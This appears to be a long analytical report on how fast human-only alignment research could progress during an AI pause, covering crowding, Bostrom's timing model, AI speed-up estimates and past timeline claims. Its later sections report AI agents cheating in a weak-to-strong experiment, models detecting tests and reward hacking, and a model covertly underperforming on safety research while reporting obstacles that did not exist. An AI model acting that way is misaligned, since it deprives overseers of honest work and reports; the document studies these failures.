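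Nobody knows how many researchers alignment could use before extra ones stopped helping. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than this ceiling has, which suggests that a field of a thousand or so still has room to grow. He says the ceiling for AI research has barely been studied, and proposes giving growing numbers of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when the extra ones stop helping. Much of alignment isn't well defined, so its ceiling could be lower than such a test would suggest.

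Copies of the frozen model would face the same limits. If 9,000 copies, each as productive as a person, joined 1,000 human researchers, the workforce would grow tenfold, but at λ = 0.5 research would go only about 3.2 times as fast. Copies may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same information and share their records instantly. But they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr".

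### More people or more time

A government that wanted 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work could pay 1,000 people for ten years or 5,000 people for two. The table compares the two plans' cumulative effort after adjusting for crowding, with the ten-year plan set to 100. It also includes a line of research that needs eight consecutive years.

| | 1,000 people for ten years | 5,000 people for two years |
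|---|---|---|
| Effort at λ = 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Effort at λ = 0.75 | 100 | 67 |
| Effort at λ = 0.5 | 100 | 45 |
| Eight-year line of research | Finished | A quarter finished |

The two plans would produce equal progress only if crowding didn't slow researchers down and no step depended on an earlier one. The comparison also favors the short plan, because it counts all 5,000 people as fully trained from the first day.

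Hiring quickly still makes sense for work that is easy to divide, such as testing a frozen model for thousands of kinds of misbehaviour. It also makes more sense at the start of a long pause than in a short one, because newcomers have time to become useful and then pursue an idea for several years. Uncertainty about how long a pause will last reduces the amount of serial work done in it, because few people will start an eight-year project if training might resume in two years, even if the pause ends up lasting ten.

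If Soares's figure of 25 years were right, researchers could not start and finish the hardest parts of alignment during a pause of a few years. But work done before the pause counts too. Someone who began a line of research 15 years before the pause would need ten more years to finish it, and the pause might only have to last that long.

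## Whether research slows when models stop improving

More people and more time help only if researchers still have something to work on. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would remove much of what they work on, because alignment researchers learn mainly by experimenting on increasingly capable models. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises the debate in which Belrose made this argument. The participants all thought AI might be very dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help.

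### The argument for a research winter

Belrose describes alignment research as a feedback loop. Researchers watch how a model behaves, choose a correction, apply it and watch again. The argument runs like this:

1. Useful alignment research needs experiments on capable models.
2. A pause fixes the models that researchers can experiment on.
3. Progress therefore falls off during a pause.

Belrose expected a "winter" in which some good work would continue, but plausible false ideas would become widely accepted because nobody could run the experiments to refute them. The precedent was the period before 2020, when the field had no capable language models and mostly produced theory.

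The conclusion also requires that researchers run out of useful experiments on the frozen models before the pause ends. Biologists have kept learning from the same species of fruit fly for a century. Whether alignment researchers could keep learning from the frozen models for a few years depends on how many faults and unexplained behaviours those models have.

A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Stronger models have given researchers new behaviour to study every year, which would mean that the constant *a* in the research equation has been rising. During a pause, *a* would stop rising, so researchers would keep making progress, but more slowly than a forecast based on earlier years would suggest.

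The models available to researchers could still change somewhat during a pause. If the agreement allowed it, researchers could train small models, including deliberately faulty ones like the model that Anthropic gave a hidden objective. Existing models might also get somewhat stronger as computing gets cheaper, because they do better when they can try many answers and check them. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years.

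Belrose also predicted that governments would require approval for safety experiments during a pause. That would slow researchers down however good their models were.

### What the early theorists produced

The years before large language models are the closest thing to a test of whether people can do useful alignment research without capable models. MIRI, founded in 2000, was central to alignment research in those years. During the 2010s its researchers looked for the mathematics of reasoning, planning and decision-making that any advanced AI would need, a programme they called agent foundations.

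One of its best-known results, from 2016, is logical induction. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it cannot describe someone who thinks an unproved theorem is 60% likely to be true. Logical induction treats such probabilities as market prices for bets, set so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

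MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a result by Andrew Critch about programs that can read each other's code. Critch extended Löb's theorem, which concerns what a logical system can prove about its own proofs, to programs with limited computing power, and derived a condition under which such programs cooperate. MIRI singled out two other pieces of theory that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames describe different ways to divide an agent from its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to make decisions when none of your hypotheses is exactly right. Work on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, mainly showed that the problem was harder than expected.

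Researchers could do nearly all of this theoretical work with pen and paper. A pause would not slow it directly, and a ban on AI labour would only return theorists to the way they worked before they used AI.

Critics doubt that the results help anyone align a real model. Belrose thinks the early theory achieved very little and may have done harm, for example by teaching people to expect AIs that rigidly maximise a fixed goal. Belrose's criticism included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that the book got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research later took. After reading the argument that followed, Alexander concluded that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points but most of his practical guesses now seemed outdated.

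Belrose also said that MIRI had admitted the utter failure of its efforts, but MIRI's own account was more qualified. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, might arrive sooner than they had thought. That year MIRI began new projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress on these projects, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that they had "largely failed". A MIRI employee said in a comment that MIRI was scaling back the newer projects and would continue its work on agent foundations.

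So the admission that people usually quote is about the part of MIRI's work that involved the most programming, and it isn't evidence that theory failed for lack of experiments. This doesn't vindicate the theory, because MIRI's leaders found none of the other directions promising enough to concentrate on. In January 2024 MIRI called it very unlikely that the field would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and by December MIRI (2024) was mainly trying to persuade governments and the public that frontier AI research had to stop.

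The early field was also tiny. If it grew by 28% a year to reach the 300 technical researchers that McAleese counted in 2022, it had done about 650 researcher-years of work in total by the end of 2019. A field of 800 people does more than that in a year. One commenter in a later debate about slowing AI said that, relatively speaking, the world had put almost no effort into theoretical alignment. If theory mostly needs serial time, as Soares believes, 800 people can't make up for that neglect in a year. But a poor record from so few people is weak evidence about what a much larger group would do.

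### How much work today's models offer

Belrose was imagining a pause that left researchers with models no more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well and found it hard to imagine the model being substantially more aligned, setting aside people's success in tricking it. If that was right, researchers had little alignment work left to do on GPT-4.

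A pause that began at the end of 2026 would freeze far stronger models with more faults to study. Some still cheat on most tasks in a public test of reward hacking, and models now often detect that they are being tested. Researchers could not have learned how to test such models by experimenting on ones that don't recognise tests. The behaviour they most need to understand has only recently become common enough to study, and a pause would give them time to study it.

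Much work on older models is also unfinished. Redwood Research's 2022 study of GPT-2 small explained only one narrow skill of a model that was already three years old. In a forum discussion about slowing AI, one participant raised the comparison between aligning AGI now and trying to make jetliners safe while the world still flies turboprops, and answered that nobody has made the turboprops safe yet.

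The jetliner comparison still supports the worry that methods developed on the frozen models will fail on the next ones. One commenter gave the example of a safety method with a 25% chance of failing at each new generation of models. That method would have a 32% chance of still working after four generations (0.75⁴), and nobody could test it on later generations during a pause.

Researchers can still test whether a method carries over to newer models by using the generations that already exist. A team could develop a method using only a model from 2024, then try it unchanged on models from 2025 and 2026. If most methods still worked on both, that would be some evidence that they would work on the next generation. A method could still fail because of an ability that no existing model has, and researchers could find that out only by increasing capabilities in small steps after the pause.

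A sudden stall is therefore unlikely in a pause of a few years. Research would probably slow gradually as researchers used up the best experiments, and the slowdown would matter more in a ten-year pause than in a two-year one.

### Pausing early, late or only partly

If capable models make research more productive, a pause should start as late as is safe. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". The leading developers would stop just before building dangerous AI and resume just before their rivals caught up, so with a two-year lead they would pause for almost two years. The weakness of this plan is that they may not know how close they are to dangerous AI or how large their lead is.

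A conditional pause addresses the first of these problems by setting the trigger in advance. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab proposed one in the same debate. Developers would stop when a model passed a test of dangerous ability, for instance by completing, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. They could continue once they had shown that the danger wouldn't arise. The researcher favored this approach mainly because it would give safety teams more time with powerful models. It might also give them more time overall, since clearer evidence of danger should make governments willing to pause for longer.

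Another commenter guessed that a year with quite advanced AI might be ten times as useful to safety researchers as a year with the models available at the time. If so, pausing one year too early would waste most of that year. But the same commenter also argued that discarding bad theories and finding better ones takes serial time. An early pause gives theorists that time just as well as a late one. The guess also doesn't separate what researchers learn by studying an advanced model from the work the model does for them, and only what they learn counts towards the human-only baseline.

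The committee in this report's example is already in a conditional pause, triggered by a danger threshold. Its researchers would have the most capable model in existence to study, so the worry that a pause would return alignment research to the theoretical work of the 2010s applies least to them.

The 2026 forum essay *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes slowing AI down instead of halting it. The amount of progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years, and the slowdown would continue until superintelligence, so nobody would have to choose the right moment to start or stop. The essay supports the AI 2040 plan's idea of using hardware to detect whether chips are training a model or only running one. It also suggests that the leading labs could coordinate to slow their releases step by step.

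Over two years of such a slowdown, models would improve 20 to 40% as much as they did in 2025. Researchers would get new behaviour to study, but they would also have to keep checking that their older results still held. One critic answered that a pause has the same benefits and is simpler to enforce. The critic added that if researchers got stuck without better models, governments could lift the pause and let capabilities rise slowly. Another proposed progress in steps, with a halt after each one until scientists broadly agree that they understand the strongest existing models. This would suit human researchers well, but only if they could reach such agreement.

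### Bostrom's phases of safety progress

The most detailed attempt to quantify this is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks how long people should wait before launching AGI if waiting makes it safer but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In his model, safety progress is a fall in the probability that the launch ends in catastrophe, and its speed depends on the phase.

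| Phase | What researchers do | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study weaker systems and develop theory before AGI exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | Probe and adjust the actual system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | Continue with harder problems, helped by advanced AI tools | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | Work on what is left at about the old speed | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Do fundamental research or develop new kinds of AI | No limit | 2% |

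The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. To combine the phases, Bostrom turns each yearly fall *g* into a continuous rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If the risk starts at p₀ and researchers spend t₁ years in one phase, t₂ in the next and so on, it becomes

p = p₀ × exp(−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …))

This is the same as multiplying the starting risk by (1 − *g*)ᵗ for each phase. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI is ready at once, so there is no Phase 1, and risk falls 5% a year in Phase 2c. From a starting level of 50%, risk falls to 50% × 0.3^0.3, or about 35%, in the first 0.3 years. It is then multiplied by 0.75 for the next year and by 0.95⁵ for the five years after that.

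| Years since AGI was ready | Risk if it starts at 50% | Risk if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 (end of 2a) | 35% | 56% |
| 1.3 (end of 2b) | 26% | 42% |
| 6.3 (end of 2c) | 20% | 32% |
| 16.3 (ten years into 2d) | 17% | 26% |

In the left-hand case, researchers achieve more in the first four months than in the five years after Phase 2b. The best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after 1.3 years in that case, and after 6.3 years if the risk starts at 80%. The difference depends on whether another year reduces the risk enough to outweigh the losses from waiting. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year, and he values benefits 3% less for every year of delay. Once the risk is 26%, another year raises the chance of success only from 74% to 75%, which isn't enough to justify the delay. At 42%, another year raises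 it from 58% to 60%, which is just about enough.

The same reasoning explains an odd feature of his results, which is that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour a short wait. It is easiest to see in his simplest model, which has a single constant rate and no discounting. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, which Bostrom puts at 1 in 1,400 because he expects AGI to cure ageing. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model says to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives these waits:

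| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | About 1 year |

If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, the risk falls to about 1% after 1.7 years, and waiting longer would gain little. Only rates in between justify a long wait. In the model, a brief pause is best both when research is very fast and when it is nearly hopeless, so a recommendation to pause briefly doesn't show that safety research is going well.

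These waiting times depend on counting only the interests of people alive today. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that this choice of ethics settles the answer before the modelling begins. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth and wanted to see what it implies. A committee that also cared about future generations would probably wait much longer. It could still use his phases, since they describe how fast research goes, whatever value anyone places on the result. But their rates are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured.

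If the rates are roughly right, a two-year pause during Phase 1 would lower a 50% risk to between 41% and 45%, while a two-year pause starting when AGI is ready would lower it to about 25%. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it at scale.

### The fast phases without AI help

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect a burst of progress once AGI exists. Researchers can study the real system, and they can use its abilities to speed up their work. In a human-only pause, they would have only the first advantage. Bostrom doesn't say how much each contributes.

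One way to separate them is to suppose that AI help makes the work in the fast phases go some number of times faster, and that people alone would do the same work in the same order. With a speed-up of two, 1.3 years of human-only work would get as far as 0.65 years of assisted work. Starting from a risk of 50%, Bostrom's rates then imply the following:

| AI speed-up behind Bostrom's rates | Risk after 1.3 years without AI | Time people alone need to reach 26% |
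|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 1.3 years |
| 2 times | 32% | 2.6 years |
| 4 times | 35% | 5.2 years |
| 10 times | 43% | 13 years |

If AI made researchers four times faster, people alone would still remove 15 of the 24 percentage points that they would remove with its help, because they would do the easiest and most valuable work first. AI would matter much more for the harder problems that followed. In a short pause that starts late, human researchers could therefore be much slower than AI-assisted ones and still achieve more than half as much.

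That result holds only if people can find the early gains by themselves. Some of those gains might require reading millions of transcripts or running thousands of experiments within a few weeks, which no human team could do fast enough to be useful. If Phase 2a consisted mostly of such work, people without AI might progress at closer to the Phase 1 rate. At 5% a year, they would lower the risk from 50% to only 47% in the same 1.3 years.

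## What comparisons of human and AI researchers show

How much people could do alone in those first months depends on the AI speed-up, the factor by which AI help accelerates research. The committee also needs this number to measure the human-only baseline. By late 2026 alignment researchers use AI every day, so using their current output as the baseline would set it too high.

### Dividing out the speed-up

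Once the speed-up is known, the correction is simple:

human-only progress per year = present progress per year / AI speed-up

If the field now makes 12 units of progress a year, people alone would make six units if AI doubles the field's speed, three if AI makes it four times as fast, and one if AI makes it 12 times as fast.

The speed-up has to cover research as a whole, including the parts AI doesn't help with. If AI makes a share *f* of the work go *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

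speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

A researcher who used to spend half of each project writing code, and now writes it 12 times faster, finishes projects only about 1.8 times as fast. Even writing code instantly would only double the researcher's speed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition of labour acceleration. A company has a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if its AI is as useful to it as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without AI. The post responds to the poll in which Anthropic's researchers put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, and it calls a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely.

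Dividing is also correct only if AI multiplies what people produce. If AI instead adds four of the 12 units regardless of how much people produce, the committee should subtract those four and get a baseline of eight.

### Estimates from trials, surveys and AI companies

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work. METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list the tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

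METR considers the second trial unreliable because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one person finished none of the tasks that had to be done that way. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. The same reluctance will make it harder every year to measure how much people get done without AI.

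People at AI companies report far larger gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding code at eight times their earlier rate, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By October, employees using the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called those polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had criticised an earlier survey on similar grounds, including its sample size and how it framed its questions.

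METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the best estimate for a whole company. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

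If the other 20% would have happened anyway, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra AI help. On that assumption, the extra help multiplied the pace by about 1.6. Researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period, so the speed-up over no AI at all must be higher. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks it may exaggerate the improvement.

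Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public version, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely. Anthropic's own figures have also risen. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it was not yet making two years of progress in one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR found that the August report understated the acceleration.

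The last column below shows what each speed-up would imply for the share of present output that people could produce alone.

| Evidence | Who | Speed-up | Human-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Experienced programmers | 0.84 | 119% |
| METR trial, late 2025 | New participants | 1.04 | 96% |
| METR trial, late 2025 | Returning participants | 1.2 | 82% |
| METR assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic as a whole | 1.6 | 62% |
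| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | Research staff | 4 | 25% |
| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | Users of the best internal model | 12 | 8% |

AI improved a lot between the first row and the last, but that can't explain the difference between the two October figures. A twelvefold speed-up on half the work would make the whole only about 1.8 times faster, so the polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right if they measure different things. For a leading company in late 2026, an overall speed-up of about two times is a reasonable guess. Researchers elsewhere have weaker models and probably gain less.

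### Two researchers and nine copies of Claude

Those estimates come from programming and the development of more capable models. Two experiments have compared people and AI on alignment problems directly.

The first used weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale imitation of people overseeing an AI more capable than they are. A weak model plays the human and a stronger model plays the advanced AI. The weak model shows the strong one what it considers good answers, many of which are wrong, and researchers look for training methods that help the strong model do better than its teacher. They score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

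share recovered = (strong model's result − teacher's result) / (strong model's best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 65% recovers a quarter of the gap. A score of 0 means the strong model only matches its teacher.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, including the computing for training. At $150 an hour, the rate a later Anthropic study paid experienced researchers, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost about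 $17,000 before computing.

We can't calculate a speed-up from this result, because the two people stopped before reaching 0.97. They might have needed another month, or they might never have reached it by adjusting existing methods.

The agents' methods also worked less well when Anthropic tested them on other tasks and on a Claude model. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics tasks it hadn't been built for, but only 0.47 on coding tasks. The second-best method made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so a better trial might have had a different result. Still, an agent can get close to a perfect score on a small problem without yet having a method that developers can use.

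Some agents cheated. On mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. The agents recovered more than four times as much as the humans when Anthropic gave each one a different starting point. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much as the humans.

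### Ideas from 28 researchers

A second experiment tested more problems and more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received its scores. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

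The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Each person had already written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. They never saw the results, so they could not revise their ideas.

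The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea improved the safety score without failing the test of general abilities.

The difference in the number of ideas tried explains much of this result. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and people supplied about four. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, the agents would win on any one fault 97% of the time, and on all seven about 80% of the time. Winning on all seven is therefore weak evidence that the agents had better ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading labs might have done better with more time and resources.

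The experiment also involved very little human research, at most 240 hours (thirty ideas at eight hours each), or about an eighth of a researcher-year. A two-year pause with 1,000 researchers would contain 2,000 researcher-years, and the researchers could revise their ideas as often as the experiments allowed. The study is much better evidence of how much AI would add on measurable faults than of how little people would achieve without it.

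Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that on problems like these, AI adds a separate amount of progress, which the committee should subtract, more than it multiplies what people are doing at the time. But the agents still depended on earlier human work, including the benchmarks. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one approach from the literature. In a single test, agents without a literature review closed 21% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 29% for agents with one.

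The agents' methods may also be useful on larger systems. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. Training on this data raised the unfinished model's score to 65% on an audit limited to the same ten faults, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Nobody has tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

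### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics shows what AI can do in a field where people can count and check results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks. The average solution took computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the solved problems included 90 of the 500 leading open problems.

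Turning such counts into a speed-up is difficult, even in mathematics. Thomas Bloom's public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős marked 111 as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year, but some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed or confirmed, as Quanta Magazine (2026) explains. OpenAI also drew on a different set of problems, so dividing one count by the other wouldn't give a speed-up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that submissions of mathematics papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that their value was hard to quantify. It also found that reports of serious software security flaws had grown more slowly than reports of minor ones. METR's crude alternative for mathematics excludes trivial results by counting only solutions to problems on pre-existing lists, such as the Millennium Prize problems.

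### Why alignment may not follow

OpenAI's agents solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems it gave them, or roughly 9%. That is a good result because mathematicians can tell a proof from a failed attempt, and software can check a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI supplied formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems. It later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a formal proof.

Suppose agents produced 4,000 proposals for keeping a superintelligent AI under control, and 9% of them would work. Unless someone could tell which ones would work, a developer who picked a convincing proposal would probably choose one that failed. Current judges are poor at this, since the best AI model in *TASTE* agreed with experts on only 60% of pairs of research proposals.

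Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks without a clear test of success, and many of those are hard for people to supervise, so both people and AI agents could miss systematic errors. Missing an error is more dangerous than knowingly failing to find a solution, because the team would go ahead and train the next model when it could have waited.

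People can check the AI's work themselves, but that limits the speed-up. If checking used to take a fifth of research time and AI makes everything else instant, research goes at most five times as fast.

Experiments could also be slower. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied learned within about half an hour whether a method had worked. Some faults may appear only when an AI works by itself for days. A three-day test would take up equipment that could otherwise run about 144 half-hour tests. Chen and colleagues expect alignment progress to continue in that case but perhaps to fall behind progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

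### A model that did less on safety research

An AI might also put less work into alignment than into other research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did this covertly. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

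OpenAI tested whether models perform differently on coding tasks when the work is presented as safety research rather than capabilities research. Each task had two versions with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both.

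Open refusals explain little of the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the gap was still five percentage points after OpenAI excluded them. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every case where the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but couldn't rule out motives the model never wrote down. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%.

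This means a speed-up measured on capabilities work could be too high to use in the baseline for alignment. Suppose AI makes capabilities research 1.6 times as fast and adds only ten sixteenths as much to safety research. The speed-up for safety would then be about 1.4, and people working without AI would produce 73% of present safety output instead of 62%. The correction is probably smaller for the field as a whole, because this result comes from one model on one set of coding tasks, and researchers can use other models.

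If the committee is deciding about one frozen model, it can't switch models so easily. It could run the same kind of paired test before assigning any research, though a model that recognised the test might work harder during it than afterwards.

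## Past claims about what more years would achieve

The committee could also consider past claims about what a given number of years would achieve. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and some of the researchers most worried about AI have made such claims. These researchers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The answers range from a few months to more than 30 years, partly because the people giving them had different goals in mind and expected different workers to reach them.

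| Date | Claim | Time | Goal | Who does the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause | At least six months | Shared safety rules for AI developers | AI companies and outside experts | No company agreed to pause |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky's response to the letter | At least 30 years | Superhuman AI that doesn't kill everyone | Researchers | No halt |
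| July 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Four years | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | People at first, then AI | OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months |
| April 2025 | Dario Amodei on interpretability | By 2027 as a goal, five to ten years as a bet | Reliably detect most problems in a model | Researchers with some AI help | No sign of success by December 2026 |
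| October 2025 | Greenblatt's Plans A, B and C | About ten years, one to three years, two to nine months | Lower the risk of an AI takeover | People and AI | Nobody has adopted Plan A |
| 2025 | MIRI's proposed agreement | No fixed end | Make superintelligence safe to develop | Not specified | No agreement |
| July 2026 | AI 2040: Plan A | About ten years | Alignment that holds for superintelligence | Mostly AI | Nobody has adopted it |
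| July 2026 | Kokotajlo on people alone | Probably more than ten years | The same | People only | Nobody has tried |

### Six months for a set of rules

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000 people, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the labs and independent experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the rules was meant to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

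AI companies adopted some safety rules without a pause. Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, six months after the letter, and OpenAI followed in December. But each company wrote its own rules, and several have since weakened theirs. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established".

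Three and a half years of ordinary competition didn't produce what the letter's signatories wanted from a six-month pause. The main obstacle was probably getting rivals to agree, so the letter is poor evidence about how fast people solve technical problems.

### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains the most specific promise. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. It would first build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. Few others have given a test of success, but OpenAI said the team would have to produce evidence that convinced machine learning and safety researchers that it had succeeded.

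OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. This was a fixed amount, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would be only 2% of it. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the pledged computing power, citing people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

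The team had worked for less than a quarter of its planned four years, without the promised resources, so its end doesn't show that four years was too short. But Leike had described the intermediate steps in a 2023 interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, and the committee can compare them with what the whole field has done since.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Know how to make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, so that nearly all the remaining work is engineering |
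| July 2026 | Mostly finish building it |
| July 2027 | Use it to work out how to align superintelligence |

People would have had to do most of the first step. Leike's team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to help much. AI tools still helped only modestly in late 2025. In an informal poll that Leike mentions in *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep the tools. If the managers valued the tools correctly, the tools made a team at most a third more productive. The first step is therefore close to a forecast of what people could do by themselves in two years.

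The field seems to have missed that target. In January 2026 Leike wrote that his team hadn't made much progress on supervising hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on this for a good part of 2025. In September Pachocki described weaknesses in both of the main ways to train a model to behave well. Rewarding good behaviour can fail in situations the training didn't cover. Teaching a model from well-behaved examples can fail if later training pushes the model to achieve very hard objectives, because it may learn to reinterpret its good intentions as excuses.

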